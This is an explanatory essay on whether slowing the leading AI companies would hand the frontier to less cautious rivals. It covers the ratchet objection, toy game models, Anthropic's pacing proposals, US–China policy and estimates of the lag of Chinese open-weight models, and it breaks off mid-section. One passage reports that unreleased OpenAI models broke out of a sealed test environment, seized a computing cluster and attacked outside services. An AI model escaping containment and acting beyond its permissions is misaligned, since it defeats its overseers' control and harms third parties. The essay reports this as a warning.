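# The argument that slowing the leading AI developers hands the frontier to less cautious ones

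## What the reply says and which objection it answers

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable AI models. Several of them warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. Critics and some insiders therefore propose that these companies slow down. The usual reply is that this would make matters worse, because developers who care less about safety would overtake them and build the most dangerous systems in their own way. The argument was already familiar in 2022. It became a practical question in 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of US AI companies asked their government to help develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, according to Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

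### The terms of the dispute

The *frontier* is the highest level of capability that any AI developer has reached at a given time. A *leader* is a developer at or near the frontier. In this debate, the word nearly always means a US company that says it puts safety first, such as Anthropic. A *follower* is any developer further back, in the US or elsewhere, whether it sells access to its models or gives them away.

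Many followers publish *open-weight models*. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and change it. A developer that posts weights for download cannot recall them or prevent others from removing its safeguards. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that if a developer trains such a model not to hack, anyone in the world can download it and train it to hack again. He adds that China produces the best open-weight models, which helps explain why people tend to conflate "open" and "foreign" in this argument.

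*Compute* is the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run models. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower puts many questions to a leader's model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same ability from scratch.

The *lead* is how far a leader is ahead of a follower, and people measure it in time or in capability. Alexander puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and says the gap has held for several years. A lead that stays constant in months may still be growing in capability, because developers gain more in six months when progress is fast. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times the AI compute, and that a few months of research matter less. Compute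 is a better guide to how fast followers could advance than the gap in months, which describes where they stand today.

### The ratchet objection

People who want the leaders to slow often point out that racing to stay ahead has a cost of its own. A ratchet is a wheel that turns only one way, and the objection takes its name from that:

1. A leader trains a model more capable than any before it.
2. Followers reach the same level some months later. They distill the leader's model, read its papers, hire its former staff, and know from its success that the thing can be done.
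3. Some of these followers have weak safeguards or publish their weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a capability that has reached that point stays there.
4. The faster the leader goes, the earlier the followers arrive at each level, and the higher the level they hold on any given date.

An example shows what step 4 assumes. Let *L*(*t*) be the frontier in month *t*, and suppose that followers trail by a fixed six months, so their level is *L*(*t* − 6). If the leader races and reaches in June a level it would otherwise have reached in December, the followers reach that level in December instead of the following June. The lead is still six months, but the whole field, including its less cautious developers, is six months further along than it would have been.

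Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he defends being the leading company because a leader can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

The weak point of the ratchet objection is its assumption that followers stay a fixed six months behind. If followers advance mostly through their own work, the leader's advantage grows when it speeds up and shrinks when it slows down. A December 2026 post by tilmanr and Schaeffer, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divides the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the help that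 US models give to anyone who uses them. The ratchet objection is about US-derived gains, which increase when the leaders advance and dwindle when they slow. The reply is about homegrown gains, which continue either way. Much of the disagreement is over the relative size of the two.

### The reply in four premises

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes an early version of the reply, which Katja Grace attributes to Alexander and disagrees with. Alexander's argument is that efforts to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones would reach advanced AI first. Stated in full, the reply has four premises.

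1. When cautious leaders slow, others do not slow as much.
2. The others then catch up and overtake.
3. The others are less cautious, and it matters who is in front.
4. Cautious leaders use their lead to lower the risk.

It follows, according to the reply, that slowing by cautious leaders raises the risk.

Premise 1 holds even if followers also slow down, for instance because they have less to distill, as long as they slow down less than the leaders do.

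Premise 2 depends on how long the slowdown lasts relative to the lead, which people often overlook. A leader two years ahead that stops for six months loses ground but is still in front at the end. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an October 2023 survey of the pause debate, Alexander wrote that if the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right pause would last 1.9999 years. He added that nobody may know how close the danger is or how long the lead is, so anyone who tries this should leave a wide margin.

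Premise 3 contains two claims, one about the followers' character and one about whether character changes the outcome. Grace questions the second, because a careful team gains nothing by winning the race if it does not know how to make its system safe. If safety turned out to be easy, even a careless winner might make its system safe enough. Who leads matters most when safety is hard but extra care can still achieve it.

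Premise 4 gets the least attention. A lead gives the leader time to work on safety, but a leader that spends every month of it on the next, more capable model gains very little safety. Fist and Khan turn premise 4 into policy when they include extending the American lead among their goals for the US, so that the country has more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. A reader commented under their article that extending the lead would presumably mean speeding up the same capability work that the rest of their framework tries to redirect.

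Grace also built some toy games, which show how much the conclusion depends on the premises. Two players each choose to build a powerful AI or to pass. A player who builds loses one unit. If either or both build, there is some chance, which she sets at 50 percent, of a disaster in which each player loses ten. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. When the rival builds, building is worth −6 and passing −10. When the rival passes, building is worth −1 and passing 0, so the best move is to do whatever the other player does.

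In the same game, building is the better choice until the chance of disaster reaches 90 percent if the rival will build no matter what, but only until 45 percent if the rival will pass. Between those thresholds, which span almost half the scale, the case for racing depends on premise 1, the belief that the other side will not stop. People in the debate tend to treat that premise as an obvious fact. The payoffs are invented, as Grace says herself, and real ones would put the thresholds elsewhere.

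Another of her models poses a bigger problem for the reply. In it, the rival puts everything into capability and nothing into safety, and has somewhat worse judgment about what to do with a powerful AI. A player who invests fully in safety goes from a 50 percent chance of finishing first to no chance, so the less careful rival wins without slowing down. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because half of that safety work carries over to the rival, and losing to a half-safe rival is better than having a chance of beating a completely unsafe one. The first three premises therefore hold in this model, but the conclusion is false. The reply can be defended by reading premise 4 strictly, to mean that being ahead must itself lower the risk, beyond what the safety research does, since a company could do that research from second place and give it away.

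### What "slowing" can mean

The reply often answers a proposal that nobody made. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a short comic dialogue in which one speaker calls for a pause agreed between the United States and China, and the other keeps answering that a unilateral pause would be madness. The joke works because the argument's premises are much more plausible for some kinds of slowing than for others.

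If only one company slows, its competitors have little reason to join it, so premise 1 is about as strong as it can be. But the first firms to pass it will be other US leaders, with safety teams and public commitments much like its own. Premise 3 therefore looks weak until the slowdown has lasted long enough for a quite different developer to reach the frontier.

If all US companies slow together, the next in line are Chinese developers and the makers of open-weight models, the groups the reply is about. The argument then depends on premise 2. Tilmanr and Schaeffer argue for estimating the gap as it would be *if the United States slowed*, when there would be less American progress to copy, rather than using today's gap.

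If all countries agree to slow down and keep to the agreement, premise 1 is false. The remaining worry is that some will cheat or stay outside the agreement. Nora Belrose, whose list of likely side effects Alexander quotes in his 2023 survey, expected illegal laboratories to rent hardware in countries outside the agreement, the least safety-minded researchers to take jobs there, and the governments of those countries to seek investment while they could. These difficulties are serious, but they are as much a reason for better verification as a reason against slowing.

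The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) follows the same progression. It begins with Anthropic acting alone to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei then asks companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and after that asks their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

How a developer slows matters just as much. A full stop gives up a lead fastest. Followers who are six months behind, measured at their own speed, and who do not slow down would catch up in six months if the leader stopped, in a year if it continued at half speed, and in two years at three-quarters speed. *Pacing*, the word that came into use in 2026, means continuing at a lower speed. Amodei says companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm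 that they had; he says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Fist and Khan find the term vague. They would instead set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and move people and compute from that research into safety work and into putting existing AI to use.

A company can also go on training and withhold the result, which slows the public frontier but not the real one. The company gives up no capability to its rivals, so the reply offers little reason against doing this. Withholding also slows the ratchet, since followers cannot distill a model they cannot query. The company does lose sales, however, and Fist and Khan also worry that a widening gap between the models a company keeps and the models it sells would put a great deal of power in one place. Unreleased models can also do damage. Fist and Khan report that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models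 broke out of a sealed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### Two arguments that resemble the reply

The reply differs from the similar-sounding argument "If I don't do it, someone else will," which has a weaker conclusion. The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave that argument its classic treatment in a 1975 paper, which the journal *Etyka* later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country would do better without such research, but correctly observes that another candidate would take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same. He also thinks the argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their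 consequences. According to the lecture notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he holds that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference to the outcome.

Glover answers that the pure case is rarer than people suppose. Someone who turns the job down can do useful research instead, can campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite, and may make the work a little less respectable among colleagues. Some of these effects are self-reinforcing, as when each person who stops buying a currency makes the next person trust it less.

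Glover also distinguishes making no difference from making a difference too small to notice. In his example, a hundred villagers each have a plate of a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every plate. No villager could notice what any single bandit took, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a full share of the loss. A company that defends its latest model by saying that one more release hardly changes the field is in much the same position as each bandit.

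Even if the no-difference argument succeeds, it shows only that a leader may as well carry on, but the reply has to show that slowing does harm. Suppose a cautious company would build a system with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and a rival will build the same system if the company withdraws. Withdrawing then leaves the risk unchanged.

- The rival's chance of catastrophe is also 10 percent. Withdrawing makes no difference, so the scientist's excuse is available to the company. The reply fails, because withdrawing did no harm.
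- The rival's chance is 15 percent. Withdrawing adds five points of risk, and the reply is right.
- The rival's chance would be 15 percent today, but it needs another year, and safety research done in that year brings the figure down to 8. Someone else did build the system, and withdrawing made the world safer all the same.

So even if another developer will eventually reach the same capabilities, the reply still depends on how the risk when the leader reaches them compares with the risk when the follower does so later, given whatever people have learned in the meantime.

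The other argument concerns stored compute, which writers on AI usually call "overhang." AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates it with a five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train on far more compute than anyone could use before, and capabilities jump instead of improving gradually. The jump is more dangerous because it skips the intermediate models, in which researchers could have found faults while they were still small.

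That story doesn't involve a rival. It would work just as well with a single company on Earth, and it is strongest when everyone stops together, which is when the reply applies least. Alexander's survey accordingly lists the two as separate objections to a short pause. An agreement with China helps with the concern about rivals but not with the other objection.

The stored-compute argument is also weaker than its popularity suggests. AI Impacts looked for a comparable jump in the history of other technologies and found no clear case. The argument depends on chipmakers continuing to invest at the same rate while their largest customers are forbidden to train anything bigger. It is mainly an argument against stopping completely, because developers who keep training at a slower pace use much of the new hardware as it arrives and still produce the intermediate models that a stop would skip.

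## Who makes the reply and what they conclude from it

AI executives, US officials and campaigners for a slowdown all rely on some form of the reply, but their proposals range from faster American development to a worldwide pause.

### The company that leads by example

The oldest version explains why people who fear AI would start a company to build it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) opens with the founders' beliefs that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, that its effects could begin within a decade, and that it might not go well. Someone could believe all of this and decide to stay out of the business. To justify joining it, the founders also need to believe that a careful company changes what the others do. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the document, Matuschak complained that it didn't explain whether or why other laboratories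 would pay attention to safety work that Anthropic published.

Amodei answered in November 2026 with the idea of a "race to the top." A careful company publishes safety techniques that its competitors can copy, and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. It also competes for staff. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and reporters sometimes have the same effect.

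In Amodei's version of the reply, the careful company only has to be prominent enough for others to imitate. He says in a footnote that the effect is weaker, but still present, when the company isn't the leader. The usual version requires the careful company to finish first, but Amodei says explicitly that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

The footnote matters because Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. If a company in second place keeps most of the influence and causes less of the acceleration, it is in the better position, and slowing down a little to get there would do no harm. Amodei doesn't estimate how much influence first place adds. He points to Anthropic's record, saying the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

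His mechanism also works better for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a safety policy, because recruits, customers and reporters can reward them. These groups will seldom hear that a company held a model back for three months, and a competitor that does the same loses sales. Slowing down is therefore among the practices least likely to spread by example. Amodei seems to accept this, since the same essay asks for legislation.

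### The national lead

The US government sees China as the less careful developer. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). He went further in September, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026). President Trump has resisted calls to slow development, arguing that it would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026).

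Bessent's remark sets no limit on how bad losing would be, and on that view almost any other risk is worth taking. But many people who want a slowdown think that losing control of AI would be just as final. If both outcomes count as total losses, only their probabilities matter. Suppose that at full speed there is a 5 percent chance that China pulls away and a 10 percent chance that people lose control of AI, and that slowing down changes these to 8 and 5 percent. Slowing then helps China but still cuts the total risk from 15 percent to 13. These figures are invented, and other figures would favor racing. Anyone using Bessent's argument against a slowdown therefore needs to estimate both risks, however terrible a Chinese lead would be.

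Anthropic also makes a national version of the argument, but uses it to support a different policy. *2028*, a policy paper the company published in May 2026, argues that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier through smuggled chips, rented data centers outside China, and distillation of American models. If the US and its allies closed off these routes, Anthropic thinks they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If they don't, it expects a neck-and-neck race, in which companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

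This applies the reply's fourth premise, that a large lead gives the leader room to be cautious, to countries. The ratchet objection mostly doesn't apply, because export controls widen the lead by slowing the follower. If Chinese developers trail by 18 months instead of six, and the frontier moves no faster than before, then on any given date they are a year further back than they would have been, and the American companies don't have to speed up. Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster and export more of it, but neither requires the frontier to move faster.

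The paper is less convincing about what happens next. Anthropic supports safety talks with China and thinks they have the best prospects while the US holds a large advantage in capability. That advantage gives the US something to bargain with, but it also gives China a reason to refuse, because an agreement to slow down would preserve China's disadvantage.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests this is a real obstacle. The essay called for a slowdown and also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more proof that the US wants technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to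 widen the American lead. The export controls do make a later agreement with China harder to reach, though Xiang's complaint doesn't show that they are a mistake.

Other critics thought the essay far too favorable to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win at AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances at both. He believes China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of Qwen, a Chinese model, in six months. The plan depends on outside inspectors, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model. Leavy objects that open-weight models cannot work that way, so the plan would discourage American ones.

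Leavy wants to counter China's lead in open-weight models with more American ones. People who make the reply on safety grounds consider these models a large part of the danger. Leavy and Amodei both want the US to stay ahead of China, but many of the reply's supporters would see an American open-weight model at the frontier, which Leavy would welcome, as a loss of control.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions what staying ahead is worth. He agrees with Amodei that the US cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those,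 anyone should assume that the US would still control it. These questions weaken Bessent's version of the argument most. Anthropic's version can still hold if a lead does little more than give time for caution.

The US government will not slow AI development or negotiate with China over its speed, but it is willing to share information. In mid-September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US was open to discussing "shared risks," Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. A few days later, according to Sedensky, he announced that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that by November the two governments had a dialogue covering pre-release testing and serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development.

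### If caution costs speed

Another version concerns how competition decides who leads, whatever country they are in. In July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier," an open statement calling for tools to slow development. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, said that competition by default rewards "whichever company or country is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected this and other signers' comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

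Suppose that developers have equal resources, and that each devotes between 0 and 40 percent of them to precautions that don't make its models more capable. The rest determines its speed, so the developer that devotes the least to precautions leads. If the shares are random and evenly spread, the average developer devotes 20 percent to precautions, but the front-runner devotes about 13 percent on average in a field of two and under 4 percent in a field of ten. The front-runner's share falls because a larger field is more likely to include a reckless developer, even though no individual developer has become more reckless.

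This also weakens the company version of the argument. If caution slows a developer down, a cautious company can keep its lead only by becoming less cautious, which removes the reason for wanting it to lead. People who reason this way usually conclude that caution should not be left to individual companies. Another signer from OpenAI, Leo Gao, wrote that because no developer is willing to stop alone, survival depends on coordinating to slow down.

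The model's weakest assumption is that developers have equal resources. A developer with twice the resources of its nearest rival can devote half of them to safety and still keep pace with a rival that devotes none. The American advantage in compute could give the US as a whole similar room for safety work, but it doesn't help one American company competing with another.

The race to the top challenges a different assumption, that caution slows developers down on balance. If responsible practices attract better researchers and more customers, they may make up for the delay they cause. The two versions make opposite predictions about who ends up in front, and events in 2026 seem at first to support Amodei. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic, the company best known for talking about safety, was winning.

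One company's success is weak evidence, though. Caution may slow a developer very little. Or Anthropic may have had enough talent and money to keep up despite being slowed, in which case the competitive pressure is real but hasn't yet determined who leads. It may also have stayed in front by being less careful than its reputation suggests, as one would expect if the selection argument is right. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know what Anthropic gave up for safety and how much that slowed it down.

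### The same premise as a case for coordination

If developers race because any one that stops alone will fall behind, an obvious remedy is to let them stop together. Anthropic took this position in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that do a growing share of AI research. Favaro and Clark accept the reply that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. They also say that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and that they expect Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

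In Grace's first game, the best move was to do whatever the other player did. A conditional promise like Anthropic's follows the same strategy. If every leading developer made the promise and could check on the others, all of them could stop without anyone taking the lead. If they can't check, each has reason to suspect the others of carrying on in secret, and the promises change nothing. Favaro and Clark think checking would be hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company could therefore demand verification sincerely or use the demand as a permanent excuse not to stop. One way to tell is whether the company works on ways to verify, which Anthropic said it would do.

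The article criticizes a unilateral pause less strongly than the reply does. Its authors say that a single company could pause immediately but that this would accomplish much less, because it would change the front-runner without starting the wider public deliberation they want.

"Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. Its signers say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They want an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

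That restraint helps explain who signed. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, 546 signers worked at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI, and 199 at Google and its laboratory DeepMind, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of each workforce, respectively. There were no signers from Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX.

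Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement's wording was too soft. He compared the signers to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and who begin their joint statement by saying it could greatly improve commuting. In his view, phrases such as "security measures" make the danger sound like something ordinary methods can handle. Mowshowitz replied that the statement says about as much as it could without losing signers.

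A defender of racing could have written the sentence about competitive pressure. Bessent and the signers both think that no company or country can afford to slow down alone. He takes this as a reason to keep going, while they want to change the situation that makes it true. Pachocki has since gone further than the statement. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage from September in which he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Someone who fully accepted the reply would worry that these slowdowns would benefit the companies least inclined to volunteer.

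### How Amodei changed his conclusion

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, contains one of the most forceful statements of the reply. He called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable." He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He thought a slight slowdown was possible if democracies denied chips to autocracies, which could give democracies a buffer of a few years to use for building AI more carefully.

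Mowshowitz read this as a commitment to racing. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he objected that Amodei ruled out doing very much on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* questions the confidence behind such claims. Its author is fairly pessimistic about international restraint but refuses to dismiss it, because political will could change dramatically once AI starts transforming the world, and governments have made efforts on that scale before.

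By June, Amodei was worried about how slowly government moves. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. On September 12 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which says the industry must improve its models more slowly.

Amodei explains there that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about the risks of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show the relevant faults, and he calls them an almost endless gold mine of insight. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly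 reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment.

Two developments persuaded him that the time had come. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which he took as a warning about what a more capable group of misaligned AI agents could do.

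Neither of these is about China, and Amodei's opinion of rivals hardly changed. In November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He did change his mind about how much extra time was worth and how soon he expected to need it. A lead is of little use to a company that doesn't know what to do with it. Once the company knows, it can accept the first three premises of the reply and still decide to give up part of its lead.

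Others reasoned similarly. One commenter whom thezvi quotes had thought of slowing down as slightly delaying a roller coaster, and believed that a year's pause at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have changed nothing. He reconsidered after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew. If each researcher gets more done in a month, each month of delay adds more to safety than it used to.

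Amodei's explanation for 2023 is persuasive about laboratory research, but it leaves out other uses of the time. Favaro and Clark say that past arms control regimes took decades to build their infrastructure and trust, and that AI doesn't allow that much time. Governments could have started that work in 2023 without any dangerous models to study. A slowdown then might have produced little alignment research but still left the world better able to slow down in 2026.

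Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from his premises. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a commentary from a conservative American outlet, argues that Amodei's own argument explains why a slowdown is nearly impossible. This is a fair point about companies acting alone, which is why Amodei's plan relies on coordination. He thinks a coordinated slowdown can gain time without the developers losing their commercial position or the US losing its lead. That works only if export controls and the existing American advantage are enough to hold China back while American companies slow down.

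### Who agreed and who did not

The heads of the largest competing laboratories backed Amodei within hours. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported support from Altman of OpenAI and from Musk on the day the essay appeared. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and notes that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Parekh sides with Huang and observes that neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea.

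This agreement is some evidence against the reply's first premise, at least among American companies, since the competitors said they would rather slow down too. But a company that endorses a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the slowdown begins, and it can keep racing in the meantime while truthfully saying it is waiting for the others. Their statements are better evidence that the companies would accept a common rule than that any of them would follow a competitor that slowed first.

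### The charge of self-interest

Nearly everyone who makes the reply has something to gain from it. A company that says it must stay at the frontier for safety's sake is also saying that it must keep building its most profitable product. In his notes on Anthropic's 2023 document, Matuschak wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a company that claims it will resist them should give its readers a long explanation. In January 2026, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a trap. Quartz remarked that he was helping to lead the gold rush he described, and that Anthropic had updated its chatbot on the same day.

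Critics made a similar charge when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might want everyone to slow down while it is ahead. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with the Chinese open-source models that its proposals would hold back. Critics have found a commercial motive both for Anthropic's racing and for its wish to slow down, which makes that motive a poor guide to which position is right.

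The usual answer to the charge is that a financial motive does not make an argument false. Huang's company sells chips to most of the developers in the race, but he might still be right to oppose a slowdown, because whether Chinese developers would keep going does not depend on who profits from saying they would.

Motives matter more where outsiders have to take a company's word. Researchers can estimate how much compute China has and test any released model. It is much harder for them to find out how dangerous an unreleased model is, or whether a company is using its lead for safety work or to build the next model. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from companies that gain if people believe them. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees that an uncontrolled race is likely to end badly, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

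## Whether followers would keep their pace if the leaders slowed

No group of leaders has yet slowed down long enough to show what the followers would do. The evidence on the reply's first premise is therefore indirect, and most of it concerns how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders.

mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter post from August 2026, points out that two popular claims about China fit together badly, though the same people sometimes make both. One is that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. The other is that Chinese developers keep up by copying American models. If the second claim is true, slower American models would mean slower Chinese ones too, and the US could slow AI worldwide without a treaty. The post admits that this is speculation. It asks for a statistic that nobody publishes, the proportion of each non-American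 release that derives from the public capabilities of American models.

A larger proportion strengthens the ratchet objection and weakens the reply. People who attribute Chinese progress to copying are therefore giving evidence against the reply.

Followers presumably get some but not all of their progress from copying the leaders, and premise 1 holds for any such mixture. Suppose a follower gains ten points a year on some test, six by copying and four by its own efforts. If the leaders halve their speed and the copied gains halve as well, the follower still gains seven points, so it slows by 30 percent while the leaders slow by 50. Only a follower that copied everything would slow as much as the leaders. A larger share of copying gives the premise less force but rarely makes it false.

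### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is and how well it separates strong AI models from weaker ones, then finds the capability level that best predicts each AI model's results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's later findings on particular skills.

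The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own overall measure, which puts the strongest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has compared models on hacking skills alone, and Clark (2026) summarizes the findings in *Import AI 465*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) worked out where Kimi K3 stood when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced it in July.

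| Published in 2026 | Follower | What the tests cover | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Best open-weight models since January | General capability | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 | Digital Watch |
| July | Kimi K3 | Everyday usefulness, mostly coding and agent tasks | About 1.5 | scaling01 |
| July | Kimi K3 | General capability, on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
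| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 | Clark |
| September | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 | Epoch AI |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

All the models named in the table are Chinese and open-weight, so the gap between closed and open models is currently nearly the same gap as the one between the US and China.

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. The 1.5-month figure for Kimi K3 comes from Artificial Analysis, a testing company whose index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strongest. Epoch's index also covers hard mathematics, on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

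Developers can also train toward tests they can see. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a careless host can make a model look worse than it is. The analysis says that the main private testers choose their hosts carefully.

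Every figure in the table measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The reply is about when followers will reach the leaders' current level. Scaling01 estimated that too, using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to selected users in April. The central forecasts were that Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Z.ai would match it 8.6 and 8.8 months after its release, respectively, with a range from 6.6 to 12.5 months. A forward-looking gap of nearly nine months is much more comfortable for the US than a backward-looking gap of five. But the forecast extends the recent Chinese trend in a straight line, so it assumes that Chinese developers will keep their pace, which premise 1 is supposed to establish.

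The gap has stayed fairly steady. Epoch put the open-weight lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch's earlier *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives an average since 2023. A lag this steady could reflect copying, because a developer that copies cannot fall far behind or get ahead. It could also reflect a steady gap in compute, as Anson Ho guesses in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In that case, the followers might be doing mostly their own work with fewer chips.

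Averages may also hide how the gap widens and narrows over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents. In each, a leading laboratory jumped ahead by finding something new, and the others caught up after working out what it had done. On this account, followers depend on the leaders more for occasional big ideas than for steady improvement. A slowdown would therefore slow everyone if it delayed the next big idea, but followers could keep improving if it delayed only refinements to current models.

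### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its title on results like these, and noted that American leaders had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

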